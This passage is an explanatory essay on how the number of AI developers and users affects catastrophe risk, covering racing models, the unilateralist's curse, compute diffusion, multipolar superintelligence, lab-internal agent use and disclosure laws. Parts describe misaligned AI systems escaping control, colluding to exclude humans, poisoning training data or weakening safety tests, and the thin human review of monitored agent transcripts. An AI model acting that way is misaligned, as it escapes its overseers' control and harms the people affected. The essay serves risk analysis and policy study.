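
A risk that comes from use needs a different formula. If each user adds the same small hazard λ per year, and there are U users, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − exp(−λU)

With λ at one in ten billion, 100 million users give 1.0% and a billion give 9.5%.

The first formula has no term for users, so the risk is 21.5% whether the twelve labs have no customers or serve half the world. The second has no term for developers, so a billion users give a risk of 9.5% whether they buy from one company or twelve. Frontier capability enters the formulas only through p and λ. A weak chatbot and a system able to run a research lab should have very different values of p, and holding p fixed while AI improves hides the difference. λ is the same for every user, so it also hides differences in how much authority users delegate to AI.

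Changing the number of developers may also change p. If competition among twelve labs led each to cut corners until p reached 4%, the total risk would be 38.7%. If each of the twelve were only a quarter as dangerous as one of the original three, the total would be about 5.8%, almost the same as for the three. Researchers use models of racing to study whether p rises or falls as the number of developers grows.

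### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

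Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but matters little if they range from 0 to 10.

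Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is seε/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because the 1/n chance it already had of winning now carries an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

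An extra team therefore adds no risk until en exceeds μ. With μ = 4 and enmity e = 1, up to four teams choose complete safety. A fifth team raises the risk to 20%, and with eight teams it is 50%. If enmity were half as strong, all eight teams would choose complete safety.

The effect of an extra team is less predictable when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. An extra team makes every weak team take even more risk, but also makes a weak team less likely to win. With e = 0.5, the formulas give a higher risk for five teams than for two if μ is below about 3.8, and a lower risk if μ is higher.

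If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins. It chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. An extra team always raises the risk in this case, because the average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster at e = 0.5:

| μ | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
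|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. Teams that also know their rivals' capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own when skill matters little (μ = 1), but more dangerous when it matters a lot (μ = 5). Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information only when skill and enmity both matter little.

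In those models, teams choose a safety level once and never see what the others chose. Real labs make such choices repeatedly and can respond to one another, which changes the value of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the better system gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can still hold back, for example by having the leader race to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Hidden internal capabilities make slowing down harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't respond to a pause, or a broken promise, that it can't see.

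*Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar result for firms that share one risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Keeping labs ignorant of one another is therefore much better advice for a one-time race than for a long one. In a long race, a lab's unreleased systems could undermine restraint by making the lab harder to monitor, even if it never used them for anything dangerous.

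In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and choices also depended on what the opponent had done earlier. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this pattern. Lab executives may behave differently from participants in a game, but the result suggests that a lab's distance from its rivals may affect its caution as much as the number of rivals does.

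### Two labs, three labs, five labs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns dates and probabilities to such a race. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Hazard accumulates each month, and a total hazard of H over the race gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), the same form as the formula for users. Going slower usually lowers the risk because safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive.

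A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. For N labs, the amount it must remove is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which makes later profits worth less, π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. Both terms grow with the number of labs, because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that speed creates, and that share shrinks as labs join. Each new lab is also another rival to take the prize from.

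A month of delay must remove 5.0 percentage points of hazard with two labs, 8.3 with three, and 10.6 with four. In Gan's calibration, the probability of catastrophe by the end of the race is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. With four or five labs, each spends everything on capability research except a fixed 5% for safety.

Those percentages rest on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. In the baseline, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so the whole rise from 53% to 81% comes from labs racing harder. In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, by contrast, each lab adds a source of accidents and behaves the same regardless of the others. In another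 version of Gan's model, where every lab adds its own fixed hazard, labs may race less hard as more of them join, but total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five.

In this model, customers get whatever computing power the labs don't spend on research, but how much they use AI affects neither the hazard nor the profits that labs pursue. The results are therefore about developer proliferation and can't show whether wide adoption makes a catastrophe more likely.

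In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. Adding firms again increases both speed and risk, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

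The critical number also determines whether more computing power makes AGI safer. Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can do more safety work while still racing. With many, it makes the outcome more dangerous. Restricting chips could therefore reduce risk in an industry with many labs and increase it in one with two or three.

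Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy too early, in order to be first, when their technologies are more alike. In the worked example, a shared cause cut the risk for twelve developers from 21.5% to 11.8%, but that calculation kept p at 2%. If similar developers also race harder, p rises and may cancel the reduction. Choi and colleagues also find that competition can have the opposite effect, when firms hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments and too few enter.

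### When everyone means well

Extra developers can add risk even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who all want only the common good. Any one of them can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action has a true value V that nobody knows. Each agent estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

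If V is negative, each agent has some probability p of wrongly judging the action worthwhile, and the chance that at least one acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V = −1 and the agents' errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one acts rises to about 50% with four agents and 87% with twelve. This can happen even when the average estimate is accurate, because one agent with a high enough estimate is enough for the action to be taken, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

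Releasing model weights fits this pattern well. If twelve labs could publish a model that may be impossible to control, and eleven decline, the twelfth can still publish it. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case with the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all had kept it secret, until the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism in the late 1970s and published it. The curse also applies in reverse, when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. If a pause in AI development works only when every lab joins, the lab least in favor of it can prevent it.

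The agents can correct for this without talking to each other by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one model where true values and errors vary equally, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents and above 1 if there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such, since rational agents adjust for it. But to adjust, an agent must know roughly how many others could act. A lab can count its main rivals, whereas someone who has modified an open-weight model has little idea how many others have done the same.

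Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists adopted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend majority votes, in which one optimist is much less likely to determine the outcome.

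Some people who defied the consensus turned out to be right, which counts against these arguments. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have kept Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another reply, relies on their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that some excess boldness did them good. The historical record also consists almost entirely of mistakes that people survived and could learn from, so it is a poor guide to the risk of releasing a system that nobody could then switch off.

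Whether the errors are independent matters more for AI. Labs that read the same research and run the same tests will tend to be wrong about the same systems. If so, the tenth lab adds much less risk than the formula implies, though an agreement among the ten would also prevent fewer mistakes.

### How cheaper computing adds developers

Racing models take the number of developers as given. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it grows. A developer invests i dollars in training. Chip prices determine how many operations those dollars buy, a step they write as f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with those operations performs. Performance is therefore

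f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Cheaper computing has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, so the leader also moves ahead. Suppose the cost of any given performance halves each year, the leading lab spends $1 billion on a model, and ten others can each spend $250 million. After two years, each of the ten can match the leader's original model, but the leader's $1 billion now buys a model that would have cost $4 billion at the start.

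The number of developers above the original level has risen from one to eleven, though none of the others is close to the leader. If systems above that level can escape human control, and each developer has an independent 2% chance of an accident per year, the yearly chance of at least one accident has risen from 2% to about 20%. Counting only the leader and developers close to it would miss this increase, because that count would have stayed at one.

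This calculation assumes that latecomers are as careful as the leader. They might be safer, because the leader has had two years to find the dangers and publish remedies, or they might have fewer safety staff and more to gain from rushing. Pilz and colleagues therefore emphasize the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to others, and they want leaders to tell governments what they find. Rising budgets among leading developers lengthen that time. Performance ceilings shorten it. For example, programs that read handwritten digits were already more than 99% accurate in the early 2000s and had little room to improve. If the leader's model weights are published or stolen, others can get the capability almost immediately.

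Pilz and colleagues write mostly about misuse, but they expect misalignment to make the spread of AI capabilities harder to manage. A leader could normally use its better models to defend against weaker ones, but not if it can't control them. A leader that put safety first might also lose some of its lead. Even if every leading lab refused to deploy a kind of system it recognised as uncontrollable, falling costs would eventually make that system affordable to someone who disagreed. For the same reason, a joint pause by the leaders probably works only while few others have the capability.

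Openness looks much better in Gan's model. If all labs published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. The three labs would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Gan warns that delayed or partial publication would bring back some of the race, and that findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Gan holds the number of labs fixed, whereas in the account by Pilz and colleagues publication increases it. Publishing could plausibly slow a race among three labs but start a larger one among thirty, and neither model includes both effects.

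### Several powerful systems or one

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n treats one failure as enough for a disaster. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start closer to the opposite premise, that a few successes may be enough for safety. They tentatively conclude that people would be better off if several superintelligent systems shaped the future than if only one did.

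In one hypothetical case, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth will share those values, and people might survive with that minority's help. Even without many aligned systems, people might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

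How much this helps depends on how many aligned systems people need. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, and the chance that at least two are is 26%, compared with 10% for a single system. But the chance that at least three are aligned is only 7%, so if people need three aligned systems out of ten, they would do better with a single system.

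The calculation also assumes that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others. If all ten labs use the same training method, and it works for all of them or none, the chance of getting any aligned system is 10%, the same as with one lab. Racing could weaken the case further. If it halves each system's chance of being aligned to 5%, the chance of at least two aligned systems among ten falls to about 9%, slightly below the 10% for one system built without haste. The chance of at least one would still be 40%, so whether more developers reduce the risk depends on whether one aligned system can protect people from nine hostile ones.

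A single ally would probably struggle if attack is much easier than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this in a model of conflict between the systems themselves. The first system needs a time AT to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The second starts later by a lag LT and needs a time DT to prepare a defence. The first system ends up alone if

AT < LT + DT

If an attack takes about 30 days, a defence takes 3 days and the second system lags the first by 15 days, the second system almost certainly survives. If an attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60 days, it almost certainly doesn't. More developers should shorten the lag, since they fill in the gaps between levels of capability. They also make an attack less attractive, because the attacker must defeat every rival and may not know whether it is ahead. The model covers only whether several systems survive,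 and those systems could all be hostile to people.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems will not avoid conflict by bargaining, for two reasons taken from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. Rivals can gain by misrepresenting their private information, and neither can trust the other to keep a promise it would benefit from breaking. A follower that made concessions to the leader could still be attacked afterwards.

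Human safety depends partly on whether misaligned systems can strike deals with each other. If they can, nine of them could divide resources among themselves and leave humanity with nothing, an outcome that is multipolar but not safe. AI systems might also be able to make binding promises more easily than governments can, for example by letting rivals inspect their code or by jointly building a new system to enforce the agreement. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that systems with much to gain from trade might keep their bargains, and count this in favour of several systems surviving. But it makes humans safer only if people are party to the bargain or have something the systems want.

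But if the systems can't cooperate, they may fight, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war could kill human bystanders. Their preference for several systems therefore depends on rivals restraining one another without colluding or going to war. Human states have sometimes managed this for decades, but they rely on human labor, which AI systems may not need.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also doubt that encouraging more AGI projects would be safer overall. More projects make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems, and harder to detect and disable a dangerous one. Greater variety among systems makes it less likely that one alignment method will work for all of them. They have more confidence in measures that don't require extra developers, such as software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws, which would also make it harder for a misaligned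 system to take power from people.

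## Measurements of capability and use inside a leading lab

In the formal models, each lab's capability is a known number. In practice, only the lab can test its best system, and outsiders mostly estimate frontier capability from the systems that labs release.

### The public index

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index stays informative longer because it combines many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record about a week later. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

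Progress over the past year looks faster than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of about 154, 20 points below the record a year later. Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, so the gain could be from 16 to 22 points, and uncertainty about the newer score widens that range.

Epoch had already found an earlier acceleration, in April 2024. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs relying more on reinforcement learning, where a model learns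 from rewards for successful attempts.

The trend gives a rough idea of how far public scores trail those of unreleased systems. If a lab's internal systems improve by 14 points a year and it holds each one back for six weeks, the public score is about 1.6 points behind the internal one. With a six-month delay, the gap is 7 points, more than the difference between the last two records. This estimate assumes that the lab eventually releases everything it builds.

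### From internal use to release

Only scattered dates are public, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Besides GPT-4's six months, it reports three weeks for GPT-5. That is how long METR had the model before its release, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

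Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners got access. Anthropic did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems on its own.

Delaney and colleagues think the internal-only period has shortened since GPT-4. Three cases are weak evidence for a trend, especially as the GPT-5 figure covers one tester's access and the Mythos figure ends at an announcement. It is also unclear when the period starts, because internal use can begin before a model is finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development.

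A lab can also get more out of a model than its customers do, because it can run far more copies. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, with a proof that a computer could check. The company ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 13 million each. A benchmark score for one copy would give little idea of what 10,000 copies can do together.

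### Capability as the lab measures it

Labs have recently started to publish measurements that outsiders could not make. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the same kind of curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer.

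In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), using the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e^loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Lower values mean better prediction.

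Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, which describes the raw model before reinforcement learning. The acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, so loss could plausibly stay on trend while capability sped up.

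From mid-August to late October 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR credits much of the change to help from AI itself. They omit the words "well specified" from their opening sentence and write that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly. That is a broader claim, because much of AI research has no clear test of success.

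METR takes no payment from labs and wrote its own conclusions, so its estimate is more independent than a company's figures. But readers can check very little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

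### What labs report about their own use

Most figures on internal use come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that November. Pistillo and colleagues quote the main numbers from both companies.

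| Company | Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2026 | About 30,000 agents at any one time | AI agents doing research and engineering |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | AI leads 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | Work where agents do most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Agents' running time in the research organisation, in units of eight hours |
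| OpenAI | November 2026 | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday | The same ratio three months later |

The number of agents is the hardest of these figures to interpret. Anthropic has separately estimated that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the 30,000 agents include those that are waiting, and the same share applies, about 6,000 would be working at any moment.

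The 26% comes from a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "AI leads" is one level below full autonomy, and Anthropic placed none of the work it measured at the top level. It placed more than 90% at or above "AI collaborates", the level at which agents do large parts of a task under close direction. The scale comes closer to measuring delegated authority than a count of agents does, because it records who directs the work. But Anthropic grades its own work, and distinguishing a high-level request from close direction takes judgement. Pistillo and colleagues add that an average can hide entire lines of research in which AI leads every task.

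The ratio of agents' total running time to people's working time in OpenAI's research organisation was below one before June 2026, but it grew quickly. The ratio doesn't measure results, so an agent that fails for eight hours adds a full workday, while one that finishes a person's daily work in ten minutes adds 1/48 of a workday. The apparent growth also depends on the unit. Agents' running time per human workday rose by about 84% between mid-August and November, whereas in Epoch AI's October data, the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use at customer prices doubled roughly every month. The two measures can diverge if each hour of running time uses more tokens or a more expensive model.

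Use and success rates also varied widely between people and tasks. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a trade press article, reported that some were using up to $23,000 by November. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. In September OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

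On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. The software flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and people read at most about one in a million. Oversight may still be adequate, since most transcripts are probably routine and the software may catch most problems. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how reliably the human reviewers spot the problems that reach them.

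### How much faster research gets

A lab could double the time its agents spend running without speeding up its research. OpenAI warns that the amount of code its researchers write is easy to count but hard to interpret. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but the increase can't all be attributed to agents because the company's computing power had grown. The steps people still do also limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

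Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. It also estimated that they would need to be about forty times as productive to double its overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this conversion from productivity to progress in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that speeding up everyone's work fivefold would be enough to double progress.

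The disagreement matters even if the fourfold figure is right. If speeding up labour by a factor L speeds up progress by L^a, Anthropic's estimate implies that a is about 0.19 (40^0.19 is about 2), and Redwood's guess implies about 0.43. A fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 30% faster on Anthropic's estimate and about 80% faster on Redwood's. According to the post, better measurements of the gain itself would be hard to get but possible.

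In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. This does not directly contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because METR estimated progress on well-specified tasks, while Google DeepMind relied on an internal capability index. The two labs may also use AI differently.

### Research without an answer key

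Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could turn a research question into a finished paper. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each paper, they gave the central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

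The agents did all the engineering without human help. They also proposed ideas close to the original researchers' but dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have saved the papers.

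The test avoids some problems with ordinary peer review because the answers were not online and the judges had spent months on the same question. When the organisers of NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers to a conference and publicise only the ones that get in.

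Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models were public, and both are older than the top models in the index in November 2026. The result is therefore rough evidence of what public models could do in mid-2026 and no evidence about unreleased ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the broader method and finds that almost every earlier test of this kind lacked at least one basic feature, such as public logs or a record of human help.

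Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). This gap would explain how Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while agents still wrote papers that experts rejected. Kapoor et al. plan to repeat the research tests with newer models.

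The agents' weakness at open-ended research is only partly reassuring about the misalignment cycle. An agent that can't choose good research questions can't run a lab alone, but poisoning training data or weakening a safety test is mostly engineering, which the agents handled well.

### Public products and internal use as evidence

Someone who judged frontier capability in March 2026 by the products on sale would have missed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using. This error is especially likely in one-lab scenarios, because the dangerous system may never go on sale. But the known gaps between internal use and release run from a few weeks to six months, or a few points at the index's usual pace, so it would be a mistake to assume that every lab is hiding something vastly better. Models that labs never release and the effect of running thousands of copies are larger sources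 of uncertainty.

Heavy use inside labs is also poor evidence of adoption across the economy. Anthropic counts as one adopter no matter how many agents it runs. Labs are unusual users too, because their staff build the tools and much of their work is software that a computer can test. Even within OpenAI, agent use grew faster among researchers than in other teams, and those teams probably have more in common with AI researchers than a hospital or a bank does.

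These figures are among the most direct evidence available for the misalignment cycle, which can run without outside users. They provide almost no support for scenarios that depend on firms replacing their workers, such as gradual disempowerment.

### What the law requires labs to disclose

Labs publish figures like the 26% and the 5.7 workdays voluntarily, and each lab chooses its own measures. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the reports labs publish with new models don't make up for this, because they describe individual models at release and not how a lab organises its research.

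New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has largely the same wording as California's SB 53. Both laws require developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also review their safeguards before they use a model extensively in-house. Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively" or states which changes to a system require an update between the regular summaries. Regulators receive those summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. New York also requires developers to register, which helps its regulators identify which developers the law covers.

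The European Union relies partly on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

Charnock and colleagues argue that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what labs should report about their internal models. They would ask how long agents run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The questions would cover any model that does sensitive work inside the lab, even if customers can use it too. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, because if a lab revealed that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might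 hurry to do the same.

Illinois goes further in its SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They favour giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. In a first trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised such access, and Anthropic's promised it on a continuing basis. In November 2026 a California state agency recommended that the state require labs to report how far they have automated their research, much as Anthropic already does.

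## Counts of developers with comparable systems

New York's register will show regulators which developers the state's law covers, but not how many of them have systems comparable to the best. Analysts get very different counts of comparable developers depending on whether they go by the computing power developers use for training, their distance from the leader, or who holds the weights of a strong model.

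### Training compute, distance and possession

Training compute is the easiest criterion to write into a law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold Epoch AI used when it counted twelve developers in mid-2025. But the threshold is now a poor way to tell strong developers from weak ones. In a table Epoch AI published in May 2026, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 exceeds the threshold, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and scores about 126 on a capability index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 but took only about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Recent models from the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Z.ai also fall below the threshold. Grok 4, from xAI, took perhaps a hundred times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scores only one point higher.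 Epoch calls the Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even if it is far off, Grok 4 used much more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2 for a similar score.

Counting developers by their distance from a chosen system avoids this problem but requires a cut-off. The same table allows a rough count, measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 in April 2026. Points are converted to months at 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score has risen since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

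| Distance from GPT-5.5 Pro | Rough equivalent in time | Developers within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.6 months | 2: OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 4: also Anthropic and Meta |
| 10 points | 8.6 months | 7: also Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai |

Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score 12 and 13 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, so a slightly wider cut-off, or newer models from the same two labs, would bring the count to nine. The margins of error are also wide. Anthropic's model misses the three-point cut-off by less than a fifth of a point, but its error range spans 11 points.

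Nobody can make the third count, of organisations and people who hold the weights of a strong model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The number of holders can therefore grow without limit and without the developer's knowledge. Few people own machines that can run the largest models, but this restrains the growth only for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

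Holding a model's weights takes much less skill than training the model. A holder can run the system, remove its safeguards or adapt it, which is enough for scenarios in which one careless operator loses control. Holding the weights alone does not make the holder a competitor that pushes the leader to hurry.

### Measuring a lag in months

Labs release models every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose the leader releases a model scoring 50 in January and one scoring 60 in July, and a follower releases one scoring 55 in September. The follower is two months behind if matched to the leader's July model and eight months behind if matched to the January model. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of about five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 prefers a smooth line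 of this kind to either match.

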